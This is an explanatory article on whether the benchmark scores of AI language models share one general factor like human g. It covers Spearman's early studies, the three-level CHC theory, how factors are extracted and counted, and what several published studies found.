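# Whether AI capability benchmarks measure one general factor, and what a hierarchy of factors would imply

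## What a general factor is and how it differs from a high score

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might be a few thousand school arithmetic problems, scored by the percentage that a system answers correctly. Language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to do well on many benchmarks if they do well on one, even when the tasks seem to have little in common. People show the same pattern on mental tests. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also be better than average at arithmetic and visual puzzles.

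Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, called g, which is a single unobserved variable that accounts for what all the tests in a set share. A general factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another, so a group of weak systems can have one as easily as a group of strong ones. The term is easy to misread because "general intelligence" is also the everyday name for being good at many things.

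### From scores to a factor

The starting point is a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Here is a small one with invented scores, in percent.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 60 |

A correlation measures how far two columns go up and down together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. The usual formula is

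$$r = \frac{\sum xy}{\sqrt{\sum x^2 \, \sum y^2}}$$

where $x$ is a model's distance from the average on one test and $y$ its distance from the average on the other. The average mathematics score is 50, so the four values of $x$ are −30, −10, 10 and 30. The average coding score is 40, so the values of $y$ are −10, −20, 20 and 10. The products add up to 1,000 and the squares to 2,000 and 1,000, which gives $r = 1000/\sqrt{2{,}000{,}000} = 0.71$. The same sum gives 0.80 for mathematics and knowledge, and 0.85 for coding and knowledge.

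All three correlations are positive. Psychologists call this a positive manifold, meaning that every test in the set correlates positively with every other. The models can still rank differently from test to test. Model A beats model B at coding but loses to it on the other two tests.

A loading measures how strongly a test is related to a factor, and is usually between 0 and 1. If one factor accounts for everything the three tests share, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. For the invented scores, the loadings that satisfy this are 0.82 for mathematics, 0.87 for coding and 0.98 for knowledge. The product of the mathematics and coding loadings, for example, is the 0.71 correlation above. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance (the spread of its scores across models) associated with the factor. The shares are 67%, 75% and 96%, or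 79% on average. The rest of each test's variance is specific to that test or is measurement error.

Three tests provide only a weak check on whether a single factor fits, because there are as many loadings to choose as correlations to match. Four tests have six correlations and only four loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit. Real score matrices are larger, but many scores are missing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) assembled a matrix of 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 in which only 42% of the cells held a score. Old models mostly lack results on the new benchmarks, and developers stop reporting the old benchmarks for new models.

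### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman found the positive manifold while studying the narrower question of whether children with sharper senses are also cleverer. *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904) describes tests of the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire. Each child judged small differences in pitch, brightness and weight. The teacher ranked the children for cleverness in school, and the two oldest children ranked the others for common sense outside it. Spearman also tested 33 boys on pitch at a preparatory school for Harrow and collected their class rankings in four subjects.

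Twenty-two of those boys took music lessons, and for them he also had a ranking in music. Their correlations were as follows.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. They also decrease in a nearly regular order, and every other subject correlates most strongly with Classics. A single factor would produce this pattern, because a test with a high loading correlates more strongly with every other test than a test with a low loading does.

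Spearman then corrected for measurement error, which lowers observed correlations. In the village school, the intelligence rankings correlated with the sensory tests at 0.38 on average. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory tests at 0.25, so both were noisy measures. After correction, the element common to the rankings and the element common to the sensory tests correlated at about 1.00. He concluded that all intellectual activity drew on one "common fundamental Function", to different degrees. He estimated that this function correlated at 0.99 with ability in Classics, 0.70 with music and 0.44 with telling weights apart.

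Spearman based this law on only a few dozen children. His corrections were large, and some of the corrected correlations came out slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Spearman himself wanted much broader evidence before anyone accepted the law as a general principle. He did adjust each boy's school rank for age, since older boys rank higher partly because they are older. Release date poses a similar problem when comparing AI models.

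He also reported, as an exception, that Latin translation and Latin grammar had more in common than the general factor could explain, as did French prose and French dictation. About 74% of what each pair shared was common to both languages, and the other 26% was specific to that pair. Psychologists now attribute this kind of leftover overlap to a group factor, an unobserved variable that only some of the tests share.

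### The size of human g, and the abilities beneath it

Later studies have supported the positive manifold far more strongly than Spearman's own samples could. Across a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation is roughly 0.45 to 0.50, and g accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores, according to the summary in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). So half or more of the variance in people's scores on a typical test comes from something other than g.

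The most extensive check came from the American psychologist John Carroll, who re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century, including some by researchers who had denied finding any general factor. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that Carroll found positive correlations in all of the studies, and in each a general component of around 40%, sometimes more. The manifold is a very strong tendency, but the raw data are a little less uniform than this account suggests. *g versus c*, a pair of meta-analyses comparing individual with group intelligence, cites an archive of hundreds of correlation matrices from intelligence tests, many of which contain some zero or negative values.

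The percentage also depends on how it is calculated. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* covers four tests from a large British health study, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.41 in absolute value. In a factor model of those tests, g accounted for 40% of the variance. A principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores with the greatest variance and does not separate out the variance specific to each test, gave 55%. A figure for AI models is therefore comparable with a figure for people only if both come from the same procedure.

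Carroll arranged his results in three levels, and psychologists have since combined his scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn under the name Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. The top level is g. The middle level consists of the broad abilities, which are group factors. They include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (or crystallised intelligence), short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight broad abilities, while Ilić and Gignac give about 16. The bottom level consists of more than 80 narrow abilities. For example, *Intelligence across humans and machines* places induction under fluid reasoning and knowledge of words under crystallised intelligence.

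Carroll and Horn agreed less than the joint name suggests. McGrew, who worked with both men, recalls in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that the test author Richard Woodcock arranged the label in 1999 for practical reasons, and that both were unhappy with what people took it to mean. Carroll thought g might reflect something biological in each person. Horn regarded it as a statistical abstraction and left it out of his theory. McGrew therefore separates psychometric g, the factor an analyst extracts from test scores, from theoretical g, whatever brain mechanism produces that factor.

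Kovacs and Conway (2019) take the same distinction further. They point out that when all the correlations are positive, a general factor follows mathematically, so the factor mostly restates the correlations. It explains them statistically but doesn't identify any process that would make a person good at both vocabulary and mental rotation. Nothing in the method forces the correlations to be positive, so g isn't an artefact, though critics have sometimes alleged that it is. The discovery is that the correlations are positive, and psychologists still disagree about the cause.

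### A level of ability and a pattern of correlation

In most discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "general intelligence" means a level of ability. A system has it if it can do a wide range of tasks about as well as a person, and some researchers have used the CHC list of abilities to choose the tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure for any machine. They rejected an IQ-type score because IQ measures a person relative to a group. Machines may differ by many orders of magnitude, and the group changes whenever the technology improves, so Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale.

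In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities, as Krakauer stresses. People at every level of ability show this pattern. On these grounds, the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai suggested in 2024 that AGI, too, should mean a positive manifold across AI systems, whatever their level. Few AI researchers use the term that way, so the claim that language models "have a general factor" is not a claim that they have reached AGI.

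The invented scores show that the two meanings are independent. If every score in the table dropped by 15 points, all four models would be worse on every test, and model B would get only 5% in coding. The correlations and loadings would stay the same, because each model's distance from the average would not change. Now suppose four other models scored 96, 94, 92 and 90 in mathematics and 90, 92, 94 and 96 in coding. Each would be highly able on both tests, but the correlation would be −1, so the group would have no general factor on these two tests.

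The calculation is impossible for a single model. With one row in the table, the model's score on each benchmark is also the average, so every $x$ and every $y$ is zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. One system's scores therefore provide no information about g, however many there are or however high they are. We can place a model on a factor found in a population of models, but that placement is relative to the population, much as an IQ is.

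Psychologists have collected many rows of data from one person by testing that person repeatedly. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 young adults do nine tasks of memory and perceptual speed on about 100 days each, to see whether a person's good days on one task were also good days on the others. The correlations between tasks differed a good deal from person to person, and g was much less prominent within individuals than between them. The factor that describes differences between people is therefore a poor guide to how one person's scores vary together from day to day. Similarly, repeated runs of one language model would show how its scores vary between runs, and that variation need not resemble the differences between models.

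The level of scores and the correlations between them can still affect each other. Kovacs and Conway report that mental tests correlate less strongly among people of higher ability. If AI models behaved similarly, their general factor could weaken while all their scores rose. The correlations also depend on the population tested. Human studies test people who weren't designed with the tests in mind, whereas developers build each AI model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much the same text as their competitors use, and know which benchmarks others will judge it by. Krakauer notes that early models are therefore bad at everything and later ones good at everything, which by itself raises the correlations.

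This raises three questions about AI systems. Do their benchmark scores share one general factor, after allowing for such peculiarities of the population? Are there also group factors beneath it, as there are in people, perhaps for mathematics or coding? What does either answer imply for abilities that researchers name and test separately, such as theory of mind (working out what others believe, want and know), abstract reasoning (finding and applying a rule in unfamiliar material) and metacognition (monitoring one's own knowledge and thinking, and acting on what one finds)?

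The last of these arises because whoever designs or classifies a test names the ability it is meant to measure. Ilić and Gignac, for example, class HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, as a test of fluid reasoning, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems, as a test of specialised knowledge. Both are reasonable readings of the content, but we need scores from many models to tell whether the two tests separate in that way. If scores for theory of mind and abstract reasoning rose and fell together across every model tested, they would give no reason to treat the two as separate dimensions on which models differ, even if every model were far better at theory of mind than at abstract reasoning.

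## How a general factor is extracted from benchmark scores

With three benchmarks, we could match loadings to correlations by hand. With more, researchers usually work through five steps.

1. Standardise each column. Subtract the benchmark's average from every score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Every benchmark then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so percentages and chess-style ratings count equally.
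2. Compute the correlation matrix $R$, a square table with the correlation between each pair of benchmarks and 1s on the diagonal.
3. Find the eigenvalues of $R$. An eigenvector is a list of weights $v$, one per benchmark, for which $Rv = \lambda v$. Multiplying by the matrix rescales the whole list by $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. If the squared weights add up to 1, $\lambda$ is also the variance of the weighted sum of scores, so the largest eigenvalue belongs to the weighted sum that spreads the models out most.
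4. Multiply each weight in the first eigenvector by $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$ to get the loadings.
5. Score each model by multiplying its standardised scores by the weights and adding up.

Suppose five benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.6. The first eigenvector then gives them equal weights. Each row of the correlation matrix adds up to 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the first eigenvalue is 3.4. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of benchmarks, which leaves 1.6 for the other four, or 0.4 each. The first component accounts for 3.4/5 of the total variance, or 68%.

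Each weight is $1/\sqrt{5}$, about 0.45, and each loading is $\sqrt{3.4} \times 0.45 = 0.82$. A model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark gets a weighted total of 2.24. These totals have a standard deviation of 1.84 across models, so the model's total is 1.21 standard deviations above average. The model is further above average on the total than on any single benchmark because few models do that well on all five.

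If every pair of $k$ benchmarks correlates at $r$, the first principal component explains $r + (1-r)/k$ of the variance. At a correlation of 0.6, this is 80% for two benchmarks and 61% for fifty, so using fewer benchmarks makes the factor look stronger. Even with five uncorrelated benchmarks, it would be 20%.

Papers also differ in what they call a loading. Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks and 19 models gave a first eigenvalue of 4.50, or 90% of the variance, but it lists loadings of only 0.44 to 0.46. These are the raw weights from step 3. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each weight must be close to 0.45, however strong the factor is. Multiplying the weights by $\sqrt{4.5}$ gives loadings in the usual sense, which range from 0.93 to 0.98.

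### Components and common factors

The procedure above is principal component analysis. It rewrites each standardised score $z_j$ exactly, as a sum of components:

$$z_j = v_{j1}t_1 + v_{j2}t_2 + \dots + v_{jk}t_k$$

where $t_1$ is the model's score on the first component. Common-factor analysis starts from a different equation. With a single factor it is

$$z_j = \ell_j g + e_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loading and $e_j$ is everything that affects benchmark $j$ alone, including error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that keeping only the first few components amounts to using a factor model with every $e_j$ set to zero.

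Principal axis factoring, one way to fit the factor equation, replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with the benchmark's communality, the share of its variance that the common factors explain. The program starts with a guess for the communalities and recalculates them until they stop changing. In the example they converge to 0.6, so every entry in the matrix is 0.6, the first eigenvalue is 3.0 and the others are zero. The loadings are $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$, and the factor accounts for 60% of the total variance. The first principal component accounted for 8 percentage points more because it included variance specific to single benchmarks.

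The two methods can also differ on which benchmark is most closely tied to the factor. Radford Neal noted in a comment on *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (2021), an essay by the blogger dynomight, that the simple eigenvalue method is correct only if every test has the same amount of noise. For the invented mathematics, coding and knowledge scores in the previous section, the factor loadings were 0.82, 0.87 and 0.98. Principal component analysis gives 0.90, 0.92 and 0.96, and raises the share of variance explained from 79% to 86%. It largely hides that a third of the variance in mathematics is specific to that test, compared with 4% for knowledge.

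Benchmarks have plenty of this kind of variance. Some contain wrong answer keys, and rewording a prompt can shift a model's score. A factor model can assign such effects to $e_j$, whereas a component absorbs part of them. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on 60 models and 44 tasks in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. The two methods' model rankings on matching dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73. They then averaged each model's scores across all dimensions and compared the result with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The correlation was 0.73 for factors and 0.28 for components, though this covered only 13 models. A plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86.

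Kearns expected a factor model to predict unseen tasks better than components would. The factor model's average squared error was lower (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the factor model also used the AI models' sizes. The main reason to use common factors is therefore that an analyst who wants to know what benchmarks share should use a method that separates it from what they don't share.

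Measurement error also lowers the correlations between tests, and factor analysis does not correct for this. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}$, where a test's reliability (rel) is the share of its variance that isn't measurement error. Ilić and Gignac give a median reliability of 0.97 for their 12 language-model tests, many of which have hundreds of questions, and a mean of 0.88 for the subtests of a standard adult intelligence test. Correcting for measurement error raises the average correlation from 0.45–0.50 to about 0.51–0.57 for human tests, and from 0.73 to 0.75 for their language-model tests. Measurement error therefore explains some, but not most, of the gap between the human and model correlations.

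### How many factors to keep

There are as many eigenvalues as benchmarks, and an analyst has to decide how many reflect something real. Kaiser's rule keeps those above 1, because each standardised benchmark contributes a variance of 1 and a component below that explains less than a single benchmark does. But chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even in random data, especially with many benchmarks and few models. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance and kept eight factors, though they don't present eight as the one correct number. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would typically have a largest eigenvalue above 3, so a threshold of 1 filters out little noise.

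A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst looks for the "elbow" where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope. This works well when the drop is obvious, but otherwise two people can see the elbow in different places.

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold with simulation. It generates many random matrices of the same shape as the real data and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the random eigenvalues in the same position. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied it to 96 configurations of recent models (each a model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. The first two eigenvalues were 9.53 and 0.91, and the random thresholds were 1.79 and 1.57, so only the first factor was kept. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, selected four factors on the same data.

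Parallel analysis can miss a group factor if the general factor is strong. For example, if 12 benchmarks form two groups of six, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and 0.7 between them, the eigenvalues are 9.7, 1.3 and ten of 0.1. The two groups are obvious from the correlation matrix, and Kaiser's rule keeps two factors, but parallel analysis keeps one because 1.3 is below Zhu's random threshold of 1.57. That threshold comes from random data with no general factor, so the variance is spread over all 12 dimensions. In the example, the general factor leaves only 2.3 units of variance for the other 11. Group factors may therefore exist even when parallel analysis keeps a single factor on benchmarks that correlate this strongly.

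Ilić and Gignac had a similar problem. Parallel analysis of their 12 tests suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly, scoring 0.81 on a fit index where they wanted at least 0.95. They cite an estimate that parallel analysis gets the number of factors wrong about a quarter of the time.

The number of factors found also depends on the number of models, because random eigenvalues spread further from 1 in small samples. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) illustrates this with 19 behavioural traits instead of benchmarks. The researchers made variants of each language model, some by further training and some only by changing the prompt. Parallel analysis kept three or four factors with 73 to 89 variants, but only one or two with 14 to 18, though the smaller sets also differed in that all their variants came from a single training method. Burnell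 and colleagues had only 29 language models for *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), so they added a Bayesian factor analysis, which estimates the number of factors along with the factors themselves. The result was three factors, the same as in their original analysis.

### What a percentage of variance means

The table gives the main measures of a general factor's strength used in papers, with their values for the five benchmarks that correlate at 0.6.

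| Statistic | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total variance (component) | $\lambda_1 / k$ | 68% |
| Share of total variance (common factor) | $\sum \ell_j^2 / k$ | 60% |
| Share of common variance | squared loadings on g ÷ squared loadings on all factors | 100% |
| Omega hierarchical | $(\sum \ell_j)^2$ ÷ variance of the summed scores | 0.88 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum \lambda)^2 / \sum \lambda^2$ | 2.05 |

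The general factor's share of common variance excludes variance specific to single benchmarks. It is always 100% when the analyst extracts only one factor, so it can be interpreted only alongside the number of factors.

Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in models' total scores that comes from the general factor, g. It indicates how well an overall average measures g. It rises as benchmarks are added, because the effects specific to each one tend to cancel out in the total. Ten benchmarks correlating at 0.6 would give 0.94. Ilić and Gignac also report 0.94, from a bifactor model (where each test depends on g and possibly a separate group factor), and put the usual human value in the mid to high 0.80s.

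The participation ratio is meant to measure the effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if one eigenvalue accounts for all the variance and $k$ if all $k$ eigenvalues are equal. In the example, a single factor produced all the correlations, but the ratio is about 2 because variance specific to each benchmark counts as extra dimensions. A ratio of 2 is therefore not evidence that the benchmarks measure two abilities.

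Three papers report a general factor that explains about 75% of the variance, but the figure doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied principal axis factoring to 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks and found a factor that explains 75% of total variance. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), which tests models in Danish, reports that the first principal component of eight tasks explains 75% of the variance. If all the tests in each set correlated equally, the correlations would be 0.75 and 0.71 respectively, so these two results are fairly close.

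Zhu's 74.5% is the share of common variance that belongs to the general factor (g) in a three-factor model. It doesn't measure how strongly the benchmarks correlate. For example, if the squared loadings across 12 benchmarks add up to 1.5 for g and 0.5 for one group factor, g accounts for 75% of the common variance but only 12.5% of the total variance.

The first factor's share of the variance in Zhu's data depends heavily on how it is calculated. The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of total variance. In the three-factor solution, the squared loadings add up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance (7.79/10.45) and 65% of the total (7.79/12). If only one factor were extracted, it would account for all of the common variance. The 74.5% also depends on the rotation, which is how the analyst divides the common variance among the factors.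 The second eigenvalue of Zhu's correlation matrix is only 0.91, so a rotation that put as much common variance as possible into the first factor would raise its share above 80%.

### Missing scores, ceilings and floors

All of these calculations need a correlation for every pair of benchmarks, but most models lack some scores. One solution is to keep only the models with complete results. Zhu started with 548 configurations, of which 421 had enough scores to pass a coverage rule and 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The findings describe those 96, which are mostly systems recent and prominent enough that someone ran the newest tests on them.

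The alternative is to compute each correlation from all the models that have scores on both benchmarks. Krakauer did this to check for a positive manifold, with a minimum of five models per pair. Each correlation then describes a different group of models, so the correlations may be inconsistent with each other. For example, if one benchmark correlates at 0.9 with two others, those two must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more in any single group of models. If the three correlations come from different groups, the third could be 0. The matrix would then have an eigenvalue of −0.27, which is impossible because each eigenvalue is a variance.

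Scores near the top or bottom of a scale can also distort the correlations between benchmarks. If every model gets between 97% and 99% on an old benchmark, the remaining differences may be mostly luck and faulty questions. Standardising stretches them to the same variance as scores on a benchmark where models range from 20% to 80%. The old benchmark then correlates weakly with the others, although the ability it tests may be just as closely related to them. The same happens at the bottom. In Zhu's data, most models scored close to zero on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, so the few that did much better had a large influence on its correlations.

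### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with some of these problems by modelling the chance of a correct answer. A common version is the three-parameter logistic curve:

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the chance of success rises around $b$, and $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly. For a four-option question with $c = 0.25$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a model with ability 0 has a 63% chance of answering correctly. Raising its ability to 2 increases the chance to 91%, but raising it to 4 adds only 8 more points. Equal steps in ability can produce unequal gains in percent because the curve levels off near 100%.

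The program estimates abilities and difficulties together from the available answers, so a model doesn't have to take every test. However, the tests need enough models in common to link them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, uses a logistic curve to put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. This kind of curve assumes a single ability, so a plausible scale doesn't show that there is only one. Versions with several abilities again require choosing how many to include. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance and that parallel analysis allowed up to three, so it used three dimensions. In some of its prediction tests, two dimensions or more than three worked better.

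Kearns applied the curve to whole tasks by assuming that all the questions in a task are equally hard. Solving the equation for ability turns a task score $B$ into a linear function of $\log\frac{B-c}{1-B}$, and the resulting values can go into an ordinary factor analysis. The formula is undefined for models that score at or below the guessing rate $c$.

This change of scale can have a large effect. In Kearns's data, which cover 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, the largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the common variance with raw scores and 41% with transformed ones. When Zhu applied a similar transformation without the allowance for guessing, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%.

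## How many factors exploratory studies of language models find

An exploratory factor analysis starts without a theory about which tests belong together, and the analyst names the factors afterwards from the tests that load on them. Researchers who have analysed language models this way have kept between one and eight factors.

### One factor on two leaderboards

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The models had between 1 million and 180 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The tests were ARC Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Ilić dropped every subtest on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, roughly the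 score expected from guessing. That left 22 subtests, 19 of them from MMLU.

The average correlation was 0.84, and the first factor accounted for 85% of the variance. Three retention rules indicated one factor, but parallel analysis indicated two. Ilić kept one because the two factors correlated at 0.8 and only TruthfulQA loaded mainly on the second. The same analysis of 88 models on GLUE, an older set of ten short language tasks such as recognising paraphrases, gave the same average correlation and a factor with the same share of the variance.

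These figures are high, but the first battery consists mostly of exams in one format from one source. To check that the factor was stable, Ilić randomly drew two separate sets of ten subtests 100 times. Factor scores from the two sets correlated at 0.99 on average, but 57 of the 60 original subtests came from MMLU, so a typical draw compared one batch of MMLU subjects with another. The models are also less varied than their number suggests. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out that many entries on this leaderboard are modified or merged versions of a few base models.

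Dropping the hard subtests probably raised the figure too. College mathematics stayed in, but its average score was only 31%, so guessing accounted for much of the variation. College mathematics loaded at 0.74, compared with 0.98 for marketing, where the average was 57% and scores varied much more. Scores on the subtests Ilić removed were even closer to chance.

### Three factors from 29 models

Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, used 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of text tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, well below the average Ilić found. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which weighs a factor model's fit against its complexity, and allowed the factors to correlate. They found three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). The fit was poor, with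 a comparative fit index of 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

The language-modelling factor comes from tests that most leaderboards lack. Three of its four main tasks measure how well a model predicts what comes next in ordinary text, such as tweets. Eight of the 29 models had been trained to follow instructions and answer questions (instruction tuning). Instruction tuning correlated at −0.50 with language modelling and at 0.44 with reasoning. This factor might well not have appeared in a sample without tuned models, or in a set of tests without text-prediction tasks.

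Three unusual models also had a large influence on the results. In the factor scores that Burnell and colleagues published, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, account for 78% of the variance in reasoning. One very weak model, text-ada-001, accounts for 56% of the variance in language modelling. The Bayesian analysis used the same 29 models, so it doesn't show whether the same factors would appear without these three.

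Finding three factors also does not rule out a general factor, g, above them. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. If g alone produced these correlations, its loadings would be about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling, which would make comprehension almost identical to g. This is only a rough estimate because there were so few models, and the true correlation between reasoning and language modelling could easily be zero.

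### A few components for prediction

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, were more interested in forecasting performance than in counting abilities. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models (models before instruction tuning) on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. They describe the first as general capability, the second as reasoning, especially in mathematics and coding, and the third as mainly programming.

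To forecast performance on a harder task, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating weaker models' component scores to their results on that task, then used the curve to predict a stronger model's result. They predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, from models weaker than GPT-3.5. A small component can be worth keeping for such forecasts even if it doesn't correspond to a distinct ability.

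The programming component partly reflects which models Ruan and colleagues included. CodeLlama 7B, which had extra training on code, solved 34% of the programming problems in HumanEval and scored 31% on MMLU. The much larger Llama 65B, an ordinary text model, scored 23% on HumanEval and 64% on MMLU. In a sample without code specialists, programming and general knowledge scores would probably have been more closely correlated. Ruan and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis depends heavily on the chosen models and benchmarks.

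### Eight factors from 44 tasks

The largest count comes from Maimon and colleagues, whose 60 models all had instruction tuning. Of their 44 tasks, 25 required choosing an answer and 19 required writing one. They labelled the eight factors as follows:

- general language understanding
- fine-grained entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
- reading and summarising documents
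- truthful instruction-following
- specialised knowledge
- social and ethical judgment
- precision
- graduate-level reasoning

Some of these factors are much better defined than others. Nine tasks load on general language understanding at 0.78 or more, while the strongest loading on social and ethical judgment is 0.38.

The researchers checked whether the factors were stable by removing 30% of the models at random, and all eight reappeared with little change. Removing single tasks changed the factors even less. A few models or one task probably did not create the factors, but the way the researchers scored the tasks could also have produced a stable pattern.

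Differences in how well models follow the required format may have affected the scores. Tasks that require choosing an answer mostly load on different factors from tasks that require writing one, and the researchers kept a model if at least half of its outputs were in a valid format. Across the 13 models that also had human preference ratings, those ratings correlated at −0.83 with scores on one entailment task and at 0.97 with scores on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The two tests must therefore correlate with each other at −0.67 or lower across these models, so the positive manifold fails in at least this part of the data. It would be surprising if models that people prefer were really worse at working out what follows from a sentence.

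MNLI and QNLI, two entailment tasks from GLUE, loaded on Ilić's single factor at 0.98 (for the main version of MNLI) and 0.94. Maimon and colleagues place them on separate factors, MNLI under general language understanding and QNLI under fine-grained entailment. The tasks are the same in both studies, so the difference must come from the models, the scoring or the statistical method.

### Correlations within and between categories

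Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models but did not extract factors. Each benchmark shared at least five models with each of the others. (A shorter post from Epoch AI says there were 15 benchmarks.) The median rank correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

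The difference is small, but it could reflect real group factors. Suppose there were four categories with four benchmarks each, and every correlation equalled the relevant median. The first eigenvalue would be 11.5, or 72% of the variance, and the next three would be 0.65 each. Kaiser's rule would keep only one factor, even though each category had its own group factor.

Epoch AI warns that the correlations between benchmarks depend on the range of models tested. One benchmark in the set covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks.

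### Why the counts differ

The table sets out the main studies, together with *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, which drew its 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Basis for the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,232 | 22 | Several rules and interpretability | 1 |
| Ilić, GLUE | 88 | 10 | Several rules, all in agreement | 1 |
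| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Share of variance | 3 components |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | 65 | 163 | Parallel analysis | Up to 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 |

Parallel analysis also kept a single factor in two recent studies with 10 and 12 benchmarks, by Haznitrama and colleagues and Zhu.

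Using the same rule for how many factors to keep would narrow the range of factor counts but not eliminate it. If each study had kept just enough factors to explain at least 85% of the variance, Ilić would still have kept one, Ruan and colleagues two, and Burnell and colleagues at least four, because their three factors explain only 82%.

The number of tests also limits how many factors a rule can yield. In Ruan and colleagues' data on eight tests, the first component leaves only about 1.6 units of variance for the other seven components, so at most one of them could have an eigenvalue above 1. If the first component explained the same share of the variance in a set of 44 tasks, the others would share about 8.8 units, and several could have eigenvalues above 1.

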